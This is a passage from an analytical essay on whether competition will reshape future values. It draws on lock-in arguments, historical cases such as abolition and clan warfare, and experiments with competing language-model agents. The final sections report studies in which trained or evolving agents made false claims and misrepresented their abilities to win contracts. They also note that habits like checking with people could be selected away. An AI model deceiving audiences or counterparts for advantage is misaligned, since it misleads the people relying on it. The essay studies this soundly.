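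The conditional probabilities are easy to get wrong, because the same circumstances could defeat all three conditions. For example, if there is a one in ten chance that the future is so fractious that each condition has a 90 per cent chance of being absent, and otherwise each has about a 12 per cent chance of being absent, then each condition is absent 20 per cent of the time overall. All three are absent 7.5 per cent of the time, over nine times as often as multiplying the three 20 per cent chances would suggest. However, strong defences make conquest harder, so the absence of a world government would be some evidence that defence is strong, which would make it less likely that all three conditions are absent.

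The formula assumes that civilisation lasts long enough for competition to shape it. Assadi therefore multiplies the result by the chance that humanity does not go extinct first and uncontrolled AI systems do not seize power. If there were a 20 per cent chance of one or the other happening, an estimate of 18 per cent would fall to 14.4 per cent. The adjustment is right for extinction but may be too large for an AI takeover. If many AI systems with different goals took power, they could keep competing with one another, and human values would do no better.

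The figure is a lower bound because the conditions make a chosen future possible but don't guarantee it. A world government could allow a harmful competition to continue, or it could collapse after a million years.

The weakest part of the argument is the step from "none of the conditions holds" to "an evolutionary future follows". In the Hear This Idea episode *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi said he does not see how such a future can be avoided unless at least one of the three conditions holds. Christiano and Shulman's strategy-stealing argument offers a way, because competition between equally patient agents need not change anyone's share. The full calculation therefore needs a fourth factor, the chance that competition would select among values. Assadi's formula sets this chance at one, while the last column of the table sets it at one half.

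| Chance that each condition is absent, in order | Lower bound | With a 20% chance of extinction or AI takeover first | If, in addition, competition selects values only half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | 18% | 14% | 7% |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The last column is closer to what matters for early moral advocacy. A wasteful race for galaxies would count as an evolutionary future even if every competitor kept its values and its share. So someone who accepts an 18 per cent chance of an evolutionary future can still think competition has a lower chance of wiping out early moral gains.

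### What MacAskill's mechanisms would stop

In the Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill lists developments that he thinks could make the effects of this century's choices last. Hard freezing needs both unchanging values and protected shares, and most of these developments secure only one of the two.

Immortality, designed successors and self-modification all help people keep their values. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. A ruler who could design his subjects would not need to watch them, because he would know they would never rebel. People might also make their own beliefs permanent. A religious zealot could make their faith immune to evidence, and a party loyalist might prove their devotion by making it irrevocable. Social pressure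 could spread the practice to people who are not extremists.

None of this stops unequal growth, and Harris's model suggests that faithful copying may even make selection more reliable.

AGI-enforced institutions could do both jobs if they covered the whole world and their rules limited growth. Inside a single country, they would freeze its values but wouldn't stop it from falling behind other countries. MacAskill acknowledges that such a country would achieve indefinite lock-in only if it became dominant or could hold on to a stable share of world power. He adds that countries could sign treaties enforced by AGI if each could verify that the other's police and military robots would obey. Verifying this requires people to be able to read an AGI's goals from its internal workings, and Assadi doubts that anyone should take that ability for granted.

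Concentrated power removes rivals but doesn't lock in any outcome, since a dictator might reflect, change their mind or hand over control. MacAskill thinks a dictator is less likely to reflect well because they have nobody to argue with, and that the people who seize such power are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic. So a global dictatorship would probably have a lasting effect even if its policies kept changing.

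Technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has discovered nearly everything it can, would not stop either random upheaval or selection. MacAskill argues that it would help regimes last, because inventions have often overturned them and advanced AI would also help rulers foresee disasters and avoid mistakes. Assadi argued that slower technical change would also let selection catch up. Both can be right, because a mature civilisation would lose one cause of random upheaval, and small differences in growth would have longer to compound.

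| Mechanism | Does it keep holders' values from changing? | Does it stop some holders outgrowing others? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI-enforced institutions, worldwide | Yes, if the enforcers stay faithful | Yes, if the rules limit growth |
| AGI-enforced institutions, one country | Yes, within that country | No |
| Immortality | Partly, since nobody inherits, but the immortal may change | No |
| Designed successors | Yes, if the design works | No |
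| Self-modification | Yes, for people who use it that way | No |
| Concentrated power | No | Yes, if the power has no rivals and restrains its subjects |
| Technological maturity | No | No |
| Defence dominance in space | No | Only after every territory has an owner |

MacAskill estimates that variance will fall by a third this century from all of these together with extinction and AI takeover. If a future has even odds of being very good or worthless, learning enough to change those odds to about 79 to 21 would cut the variance by a third. That is a large shift, but most of the uncertainty would remain. He estimates that causes other than extinction or AI takeover account for more than a sixth of the total.

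MacAskill's figure is a personal judgement, so it is hard to say how much any one mechanism contributes, but much of it depends on AGI arriving soon. He cites the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave a 77 per cent chance of AGI by 2045 when he wrote. His figure is also not a direct alternative to the bound from Assadi's formula. If selection were sure to produce the same values from any starting point, choosing a different constitution or hegemony this century would not change the far future's values. MacAskill must therefore think there is a fair chance that selection won't erase such differences, but he does not say how large that chance is.

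### Can anyone keep control for that long?

In his Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book, Hanson supported his doubts about immortality by pointing out that people change their values within a lifetime. He added that bacteria compete all the time, though biologists until recently thought of individual bacteria as immortal. He also doubted that AGI systems would keep their values in a separate, protected part of their software.

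Reloading the original AGI, as MacAskill describes, deals with gradual corruption, provided the people or machines in charge still want to be corrected. It works less well for new questions. A constitution might give every citizen one vote without addressing what happens when a citizen makes a thousand copies of herself. The original AGI would have to decide what the constitution's authors would have wanted, and two faithful copies of the AGI with different experience might disagree.

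Hanson's point about rot is harder to answer. Assadi mentions the worry that a world government would decay without rivals to keep it efficient. He quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who suggested that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and might be more stable as a result. Its subjects couldn't leave for a better-run state the way customers leave a failing firm. Decay could still end the regime from within if distant provinces stopped obeying and began to compete. Assadi observes that even a million years of world government would cover only a tiny part of the time before the Earth stops supporting life. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, a government would need an annual risk of collapse below about 0.7 in a billion.

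Hanson also argued that any power ruling Earth's civilisation would meet rival alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue here". An advocate might be satisfied with influence that lasts a billion years. The objection is stronger if the rulers prepare for this meeting, because they might then put growth ahead of their other values long before it happened.

MacAskill replies to this kind of doubt with an idea he calls lock-in escape velocity. A new world government might at first be able to secure its power for only 10 years. If it used that time to secure the following 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40, it would not need to start with a plan that worked for a million years.

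The arithmetic favours him more than one might expect. If a regime first secures itself for 10 years and doubles that period at each step, it passes a million years after 17 steps and a billion after 27. If each step succeeds with a probability of 95 per cent, the regime has a 42 per cent chance of reaching a million years and a 25 per cent chance of reaching a billion. A regime with a constant 5 per cent risk of collapse every decade would have almost no chance of lasting even 2,000 years. The result therefore depends on whether each period leaves the regime able to protect itself for twice as long with the same confidence, which may become harder when the remaining threats are ones nobody has imagined.

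MacAskill thinks rulers would at least try to keep power, since it helps them protect whatever they value. If he is right, the point of no return could come well before anyone had the technology for permanent control. But even if one regime succeeded within its own borders, competition between countries would continue. Several countries could each reach escape velocity at home and still grow at different rates.

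### Holding territory in space

Defence dominance matters most in MacAskill's account once civilisation spreads to other stars. If attackers cannot profitably capture a star system, its first owners could keep it indefinitely, and any later trades or gifts would start from that first distribution. This might reward whoever arrived first or, if someone auctioned the systems, whoever was richest at the time. The race could start early, because MacAskill calculates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies within reach.

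The physics is unsettled, but some of it favours defenders. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) reprints part of a 2025 essay by Beren Millidge, who argues that invasion fleets are at a disadvantage because they have to slow down on arrival. They must carry fuel for braking and burn more fuel to accelerate it. If a ship expels exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light and approaches at half the speed of light, it needs 243 tonnes at the start of braking for every tonne that comes to rest. From 90 per cent of the speed of light, it needs about 2.5 million. Its engines also point towards the target while it brakes, so Millidge thinks defenders could see the fleet coming for thousands of years. Braking against thin gas with a magnetic sail would also give off radiation.

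Missiles that never slow down avoid these problems. The essayist Gwern, who thinks space favours the attacker, notes that people in a solar system would not see vessels travelling at a good fraction of light speed until it was too late. The warning time grows with distance. A missile flying at 99 per cent of light speed from a star 10 light years away arrives about 37 days after the light from its launch. From the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, the warning would be about 25,000 years. Defence may therefore be much easier between galaxies than between neighbouring stars. MacAskill's argument depends on defence between stars as well.

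Military analysts have studied war in orbit more closely. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that advances in weapons, logistics and surveillance currently favour attackers there, and that the US Space Force could offset this by prioritising defensive technology. Conflict near Earth is poor evidence about conflict between star systems, but if he is right, the balance between attack and defence depends partly on what people choose to build.

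Few people have estimated how likely unchecked competition is. Carlsmith gave no figure, and Assadi told Hear This Idea that he had no strong view. The reader who raised vacuum decay in a comment on the transcript of Carlsmith's talk thought defence dominance in space "significantly more likely, perhaps like 80%", and concluded that letting Locusts compete freely would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation. The 80 per cent is a guess, offered without a model. If it were right, and the third factor in Assadi's formula fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the 18 per cent bound would become 7.2 per cent.

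That substitution probably overstates what defence can do, because secure borders protect only what people already hold. Assadi pointed out in the same interview that even if nobody used violence and every star belonged permanently to whoever reached it first, selection could still favour those most obsessed with grabbing stars. The strength of that effect would depend on whether obsession made them faster. Defence dominance also does not stop people within a territory from competing with one another, so a civilisation that was safe from every neighbour could still lose its founders' values to a faster-growing group at home.

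## What history shows about values under competition

Human societies have competed for land, wealth and followers for thousands of years, so history offers some evidence about whether competition replaces values and how quickly. The evidence comes from ancient DNA, ethnographers' records of clan warfare, economic history and birth rates. It points in different directions, partly because each kind covers a different sort of competition.

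### The spread of farming

Assadi's farming example rests on two claims, that farmers outcompeted foragers and that most foragers would have refused the change.

Geneticists can test part of the first claim by comparing DNA from ancient skeletons with DNA from later people in the same place. If incoming farmers displaced the foragers, most of the later people's ancestry comes from elsewhere. If the foragers took up farming themselves, the tools and crops change but the ancestry does not.

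*Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* (Zhang and Mace, 2021) reports that the spread of farming affected local populations differently by region. In Malawi, farmers of West African origin almost completely replaced the earlier inhabitants. Early farmers in central Europe had notable ancestry from Anatolia, in what is now Turkey, but Stone Age skeletons from Latvia and Ukraine have none, which suggests that local foragers there adopted farming without much immigration. North Africa shows a mixture of immigration and local adoption. In Scandinavia, foragers lived near farmers for up to 40 generations, or roughly 1,000 years, with little or no sign of interbreeding. Zhang and Mace conclude that in most cases local people played an active part in the shift to farming.

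The adoption of farming does not show that people wanted to farm. A band of foragers might start farming because its neighbours had grown so numerous that it would otherwise lose its land. DNA can show whose descendants survived, but not whether people welcomed the change or were forced into it.

The claim that foragers would have refused depends largely on living standards. Assadi cites reviews of the archaeological evidence to argue that early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, and quotes Jared Diamond's description of farming as "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". However, skeletons are an imperfect record of health. A disease marks bone only if the person lives with it for some time, so a population with more damaged bones may include more people who survived their illnesses.

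In his interview with Hear This Idea, Assadi admitted that no forager left a written account of the decision to farm. He also said that what matters is whether people would have chosen the change beforehand, since societies tend to work better when their members like how things are. Farmers' descendants may have been content with farming. By the same reasoning, a future society's satisfaction with its values would be little evidence of whether competition had produced them.

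Farmers did not reach the Andaman Islands in the Bay of Bengal, and the islanders lived by hunting, fishing and gathering for thousands of years after farming had spread across the mainland on either side. The sea and their habit of attacking strangers protected them. In 1858 the British founded a permanent penal colony there, and within about a century the tribes closest to it fell from several thousand people to a few dozen, mainly because of imported diseases. On North Sentinel Island, a small group still lives by foraging and drives away visitors, and Indian law forbids anyone to approach.

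By 1858, outsiders had become better at reaching the islanders and had found a reason to stay, though the islanders' way of life was no less productive than before. The Sentinelese now depend for protection on the restraint of a far stronger state rather than on distance. An advantage for defenders can last for millennia and then disappear when attackers' technology improves, which is a problem for the hope that defence dominance would preserve values in space.

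### How fast cultures replace one another

The best-known attempt to measure selection among cultures uses data from New Guinea, where ethnographers recorded frequent wars between clans. In *Can group-functional behaviors evolve by cultural group selection?*, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1995) collected figures on the share of clans that died out in each 25-year generation. The rate was 18 per cent among the Mae Enga, for whom one ethnographer estimated that 35 per cent of men died of war-related causes. Across several ethnic groups it ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 per cent, with a median of 16.7, though Zhang and Mace cite the same study for a rate of 10 per cent. Soltis and colleagues calculated that a practice that helped groups survive could spread to most groups in 500 to 1,000 years.

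Their rates allow a rough estimate of how fast competition could remove a moral norm that weakened the clans holding it. For this estimate, I assume that clans with the norm die out at the measured rate, clans without it never do, and the survivors of both kinds fill the empty land in proportion to their numbers.

| Clans with the norm lost every 25 years | Fitness cost *s*, per year | Years for the norm to fall from 90% of clans to 10% |
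|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 0.06% | 6,800 |
| 10% | 0.4% | 1,040 |
| 16.7% | 0.7% | 600 |
| 31.3% | 1.5% | 290 |

These rates are close to the fastest possible, because no single norm decides every war. If the norm raised a clan's risk of dying out only from 13.4 to 16.7 per cent, the same fall would take about 2,800 years.

The anthropologist Peter Turchin thinks even this exaggerates how strongly selection acted on New Guinean cultures. In *The New Guinea Puzzle*, he points out that when a clan lost a war, most of its members usually scattered and joined other clans where they had relatives. Most fighting was between clans that spoke the same language, so a custom shared by all speakers of that language could survive any number of clan extinctions. Whole language groups disappeared very slowly, and the island still has more than 1,000 languages.

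Turchin attributes this to mountains and thick forest, which kept wars small. On the open grasslands of Eurasia, by contrast, speakers of Iranian, Turkic and Mongolic languages, and later of Russian, each spread over thousands of kilometres. So the strength of selection between cultures seems to have depended more on how far the winners could expand than on how often people fought. But Turchin's evidence is about languages, and a people's language and moral beliefs can change independently when it is conquered.

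Language loss also gives a rough idea of how much faster cultures can disappear when people switch from one to another. Zhang and Mace cite estimates that people spoke between 12,000 and 20,000 languages before farming spread, compared with about 6,000 today. If that decline took 10,000 years, the net loss averaged about 0.01 per cent a year. Linguists predict that 90 per cent of today's languages will be extinct or moribund by the end of this century, which implies a loss of 2 or 3 per cent a year, a few hundred times faster. This can happen without anyone dying. Zhang and Mace write that when cultures come into close contact, people often shift towards the politically dominant one, partly because a custom becomes less useful as fewer others follow it.

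A moral norm could disappear in the same way within a few generations, replaced by the norm of whichever society was strongest at the time. That society might have become strong for reasons unrelated to the norm.

### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

The slave trade is a good test of whether competition forces a society to abandon expensive morals, because Britain gave up a large and growing business while its rivals kept theirs. British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the slaves in Britain's colonies. British governments then pressed other countries to stop importing slaves, and succeeded with the last large importer, Cuba, in 1867.

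In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate that Britain lost about 5,000 lives in its campaign against the slave trade, mostly to disease, and 1.78 per cent of national income a year for 60 years. (The items they list add up to 1.95 per cent.) Naval patrols, diplomacy and courts accounted for 0.05 per cent. Most of the rest was lost business, including 0.55 per cent from the slave trade itself and 0.54 per cent from lower exports to the West Indies. By comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23 per cent of national income in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

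Abolitionists had expected other countries to follow Britain quickly. Instead, slave traders sailed under other flags, and ships carried an average of 525,000 slaves across the Atlantic in each decade from 1811 to 1850. In the 35 years after the ban, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. The ratio of British West Indian production to its competitors' therefore fell by about 4 per cent a year, nearly three times the fastest rate in the New Guinea table. By 1850, Britain's share of the world's sugar had dropped to 15 per cent. Other causes may have contributed, but this largely fits the argument about selection, since producers who could no longer import slaves lost market share to those who could.

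Britain as a whole did not decline in the same way. Losing 1.78 per cent of its income slowed its growth by much less than 1.78 percentage points a year, because people would have spent most of that money rather than investing it. Even if they had invested all of it at a return of 10 per cent, Britain's annual growth would have been only about 0.18 percentage points higher, and its economy about 10 per cent larger after 60 years. The sacrifice was extraordinary by the standards of moral action between states, but it was a modest handicap in competing with them, and Britain remained strong enough to impose its policy on others.

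### Why abolition spread

Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with eliminating about 80 per cent of the Atlantic slave trade, and independent French and American decisions with the rest. British naval patrols intercepted only a small share of the trade. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), they used more than 14 per cent of the Royal Navy's fleet at their peak, around 1850. They captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, while more than 2 million crossed the Atlantic as slaves between 1811 and 1850. The largest change came when Brazil, by then the main market, outlawed the trade in 1850. Kaufmann and Pape attribute Brazil's enforcement of the ban to British coercion, which included a short war that year.

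Treaties also mattered. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes one of the first international treaty regimes, which eventually covered much of Europe, the Americas, the Arab world and Africa and aimed to enforce the ban by military means if necessary. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* warns that later writers have mythologised the campaign, and concludes from it that liberal states should use force sparingly.

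Military advantage therefore explains much of the spread of abolition, but that advantage did not come from opposing slavery. Abolition spread with the Royal Navy, and if Britain had wanted the slave trade to continue, the same ships could have protected it. Geneticists use the term hitchhiking for a similar process, in which a gene with no benefit of its own becomes common because it sits beside a useful one.

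The historian Eric Williams (1944) argued that slavery in the sugar islands was already declining and that abolition served British capitalism. Kaufmann and Pape call this thesis discredited and note that West Indian sugar production reached a record in 1805. Many supporters of abolition also knew it would cost them money. In 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade although they expected to lose exports to Africa.

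Economic pressure eventually weakened the policy. Britain's import duties favoured sugar not grown by slaves, which cost its consumers at least £5 million a year between 1835 and 1846. Parliament then equalised the duties, and British households began buying slave-grown sugar on the same terms as any other. The navy continued to chase slave ships, and in 1850 Parliament rejected a proposal to withdraw the African squadron.

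Historians still argue over why Parliament passed the 1807 Act and how likely abolition would have been without it. MacAskill uses abolition as a leading example of moral change that might not have happened, and Kaufmann and Pape's account supports him for Britain. Most Britons had long thought slavery immoral, but hardly anyone campaigned against it before the 1780s. The core of the movement came from Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the Church of England. The three largest Dissenting sects made up only about 3.5 per cent of adults in 1807 and 6 per cent by the mid-1830s.

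Party politics gave the abolitionists their chance. Motions to end the slave trade had failed repeatedly between 1791 and 1805. In 1807, the ruling Tory elite saw that abolition would improve its tarnished reputation. In 1832, Dissenters and their allies gave the Whigs their decisive margin of victory and demanded emancipation in return. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that without such luck, Britain would almost certainly not have accepted the cost of abolition.

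They also argue that the campaigners cared less about universal human equality than about saving England from divine punishment for its sins. Foreign opposition may have helped, because it made the policy a matter of national pride. Rivalry between states can apparently reinforce an expensive moral commitment once a country's prestige depends on it.

Even if Britain had not acted, other countries might have abolished slavery later for their own reasons. Kaufmann and Pape chose Britain's campaign because it was the most expensive moral campaign they could find, and they say that only one case clearly meets their definition. We can't learn from a study of the one state that spent so much how many others considered doing so and were deterred by their rivals.

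Abolition has lasted about two centuries, but if its fitness disadvantage was near the 0.18 per cent calculated above, that is too short a time for selection to have undone it. Industrial machinery may also have reduced the advantage of slave labour since then. Abolition is therefore good evidence that early advocates can change what a great power does, and that the change can spread despite heavy commercial losses. It is much weaker evidence that a disadvantageous norm could survive many thousands of years of competition.

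### Customs that look too expensive to last

Many common practices seem disadvantageous. Assadi's example is nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels even though it is generally safer and the restrictions hurt their economies somewhat. He also mentions political constitutions and features of world religions that have lasted for centuries, though they are not obviously the most competitive options. John Adams predicted in 1787 that American institutions "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years".

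It is hard to know whether such practices are disadvantageous. On Hear This Idea, Assadi described hunters in Canada who decided where to look for caribou by divining with bones. The ritual may have made their movements random, so the caribou could not learn which places to avoid. Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler (2003) found that American communes that required burdensome rituals tended to last longer than others, perhaps because the rituals drove away people who would not contribute.

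Kindness can also help a group compete. The sociologist Rodney Stark argued that early Christians survived epidemics and shortages better than their pagan neighbours because they looked after one another, and that this helped Christianity become the Roman Empire's dominant religion. If he is right, competition favoured concern for fellow believers. His argument does not extend to beings who can't help in return, such as farmed animals.

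Once a generous norm is common, punishment can sustain it. Punishment can preserve a useless or harmful norm in the same way, until a society with a better rule conquers or outgrows the norm's followers. Assadi's examples could therefore be customs with hidden benefits, customs that social pressure protects, or real handicaps that selection has not yet had time to remove.

### Birth rates and the future of secular values

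Competition through birth rates is slower than competition through war or trade, but it is happening now. Religious groups often have different birth rates, and Michael Hout, Andrew Greeley and Melissa Wilde (2001) found that these differences did more than conversions to explain which American Protestant churches grew and which shrank in the twentieth century. Old Order Anabaptists, such as the Amish, have grown rapidly because they have large families and live apart from the surrounding culture. In Latin America, however, Evangelical churches gained on the Catholic Church mainly by winning converts through missionary work.

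Small differences in family size would produce substantial selection. Suppose that religious couples have 2.4 children who survive to adulthood, secular couples have 1.8, and a generation lasts 28 years. If all the children kept their parents' outlook, the ratio of secular to religious people would fall by about 1 per cent a year. Secular people would go from 90 per cent of the population to 10 per cent in a little over four centuries.

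Children often leave their parents' religion, however, and this can cancel the effect.

| Religious children who become secular | Religious share of the population in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 25% | Falls slowly towards zero |

If 25 per cent of religious couples' children leave the religion, couples who have 2.4 children on average raise only 1.8 who remain religious, which is the number of children secular couples have. Secular society also gains the other 0.6. The Amish have large families, and their isolation probably helps them keep their children in the faith.

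Assadi said on Hear This Idea that he was unsure about the common argument that groups like the Amish must eventually make up most of the population. He recommended a research note, *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, which challenges the claim that such groups will inevitably accelerate population growth again. A group's birth rate may also fall as it becomes larger, richer or harder to isolate.

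Even if religious groups grew steadily, the moral circle would not necessarily narrow. The Dissenters who fought the slave trade were a growing religious minority. Advocates need to know whether the groups that retain the most children as members also care about animals or future digital minds, and they can't learn that from birth rates alone.

### Hanson's argument about cultural drift

In recent years Hanson has argued that selection on modern cultures is too weak. Customs change for many reasons, and in his view only competition reliably removes the harmful changes. When competition weakens, a culture can drift into habits that threaten its survival, much as harmful mutations build up in a species when natural selection no longer removes them.

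In his account on Overcoming Bias, early industrial capitalism pushed other parts of life to adapt to it. From about 1900, competition between nations became the stronger force, and governments increasingly limited both capitalism and culture. Since the Second World War, he argues, fast-changing culture driven by activists has come to limit governments and businesses in turn. The comforts of the "dreamtime" have meanwhile let people return to moral preferences that suit foragers better than farmers. He expects capitalism to eventually correct the resulting mistakes, but thinks our civilisation might first fall to "insular fertile subcultures like the Amish", perhaps followed by several more cycles of rise and fall. He doubts that human-level AI would solve the problem by itself, though he finds some hope in capitalists owning and shaping AI systems.

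If Hanson is right, weak selection gives activists unusual influence now, but a later correction might remove what they achieve.

Hanson claims that "evil" activities have driven the strongest selection. One reader asked why psychopaths are so rare if evil traits are adaptive. Hanson has a partial answer. He thinks selection favoured people who pretended to serve their group while scheming with allies, which an open psychopath would do badly. Another reader objected that what people call good is just what they believe leads to survival. That may explain some moral rules, but abolitionists knew their cause would make Britain poorer.

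A more serious problem is that it is hard to tell when a culture has become maladaptive. Many of the world's richest and best-armed societies have low birth rates, so they do badly on one measure of fitness but well on another. If machines come to do most work and fighting, the number of children a culture produces may matter less than the capital it owns.

If selection takes centuries to replace a custom even among clans constantly at war, as the New Guinea figures suggest, earlier cultures must also have drifted for long periods without correction. Hanson's case would then depend on modern cultures changing faster than earlier ones did, or on there being fewer of them to select from. The loss of languages gives some support to the second possibility, because it suggests that separate cultures are merging.

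### What the past cannot show

The New Guinea figures support Assadi's point that technology now changes too fast for selection to keep up. At the median rate, a favoured norm takes about 600 years to spread from 10 to 90 per cent of groups. Six hundred years ago, Europeans were not yet printing books with movable type. A practice that suited any one stage of technology since then would have lost its advantage long before it could displace the alternatives. The survival of costly customs through this period is therefore weak evidence about a future in which technology has stopped changing.

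Values also change without competition, as people die and their successors disagree with them. It is therefore hard to tell whether a norm vanished because of selection or because people stopped teaching it. The same is true of norms that spread. History also contains no agents that could copy their values exactly or live indefinitely, as AI systems might.

Past societies also had much less power to stop competition. Britain had the strongest navy in the world and still took 60 years to suppress the Atlantic slave trade. Assadi notes that for most of history nobody had the technology to run a world government that could solve global coordination problems, so humanity's failure to choose its course in the past is limited evidence about whether it could do so in the future.

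## Experiments with competing AI agents, and competition among AI developers so far

Simulated AI agents can copy their values exactly and leave complete records of what they pass on, which past societies could not do. Most recent experiments use language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to write more of it. These models are called "agents" when someone lets them make decisions on their own. An experimenter can give twenty agents different instructions, remove the ones that fail, and read exactly what their replacements inherit from the survivors.

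Selection of this kind changes which agents exist, even if no agent changes its behaviour. A developer can also change an agent itself by training it on a competitive reward, such as sales or votes. Hendrycks's prediction that competition will favour harmful traits is mainly about selection, but AI companies use both selection and training. A trait that one company trains into its product can spread if the product sells.

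### Training one model to please an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for US congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of a message, and 20 simulated customers, voters or readers chose between them. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated each of them with a different personality.

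In the simpler training method, the model learned from the version the majority preferred and from the reasoning that produced it. In the second, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments on both versions. El and Zou compared each trained model with its original on items it had not seen, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for false claims and other harmful content. The table gives their results for text feedback.

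| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained version | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

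El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not specify a material. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80.

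The paper's headline figures make the trade-off look neater than it was because they combine results from different training methods and models. They pair a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the method that produced that gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 per cent. The election figures pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation.

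It is also unclear whether dishonesty helped the models win. Qwen's sales barely rose after training, yet it made more false claims, and Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation. Human judges preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, so they did not appeal only to the simulated customers. The experiment is good evidence that training for approval can make a model less honest as a side effect, but weaker evidence that honest agents would lose to dishonest ones, because no population of agents competed.

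### Selection that no agent knows about

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) did set up such a population in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. In every round, all the agents tried to solve the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). They all used Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model before each task.

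Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it. They picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that survivor's prompt for the newcomer.

One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other ignored mistakes but charged one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) an agent wrote. Agents never learned which market they were in, whether their answers were right, or that they could go bankrupt.

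At first, agents in both markets answered 37 per cent of questions correctly and wrote about 310 tokens each. The average agent lost roughly 210 units a round and would have gone bankrupt in the fifth round. After 25 rounds, agents in the first market were right 94 per cent of the time, and their prompts contained lines such as "Double-check your calculations". Agents in the second market were right 10 per cent of the time, and one of their prompts read "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs of the second market, every final agent descended from a single founder.

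A third set of runs had no money and replaced two agents at random in every round. Accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent. With only ten runs this could be chance, but it suggests that Claude tends to make prompts more careful when rewriting them. If so, the changes made in copying favoured accuracy, and selection in the second market was strong enough to outweigh them.

Accuracy collapsed in the second market because accurate answers took more words, though nobody penalised accuracy itself. A moral commitment could lose ground in the same way if it tended to come with a habit that put agents at a disadvantage, such as checking with people before acting, even if the commitment itself did not. It could also spread by coming with something profitable, as abolition spread with the Royal Navy. In most real markets customers would stop paying for wrong answers, but Pilgrim and colleagues point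 out that in some fields people can't check the work or don't bother.

Agents that know they are competing can adapt deliberately. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios, with each agent's real abilities hidden from the other side. The agents reflected on their results and rewrote their own instructions. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, they came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. This is closer to El and Zou's training than to selection, since each agent changed itself, but here the deception did help the agents compete.

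### Generosity in small groups

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran an early experiment on whether generosity could survive selection. Twelve agents played a game in which a donor gives up some of its resources and the recipient gets twice as much. All the agents gain if everyone gives, but each gains more by keeping its resources while others give. Donors could see how their partner had recently treated others. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors'. Each run lasted ten generations and used the same model for every agent.

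Average wealth, which measures how much the agents gave, rose over the generations only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agents using OpenAI's GPT-4o became less generous, while those using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash improved in some runs and then fell back. Vallinder and Hughes call the improvement with Claude reliable, but it happened in only three of five runs. The first generation gave away an average of 50, 53 and 54 per cent of its resources in those three runs, and 44 and 47 per cent in the other two.

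The researchers suggest that cooperation collapses if early generosity falls below a threshold. If they are right, this is the soft path dependence of a coordination game, and a small push at the start could have a lasting effect. But five runs are too few to establish a threshold, and the researchers proposed it after seeing the results. New Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors they learned from, so the rise may be partly due to how Claude writes strategies.

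Letting donors pay to reduce a recipient's wealth helped the Claude agents, although they used this punishment in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. Gemini agents used it in 14 per cent and ended up much poorer. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), a preliminary study of diners who split a restaurant bill, heavier punishment drove out the agents that ordered expensive meals. That result matches an older mathematical model of punishment, but it is weak evidence about AI dispositions because the agents carried out strategies the researchers had assigned.

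### When cooperation pays

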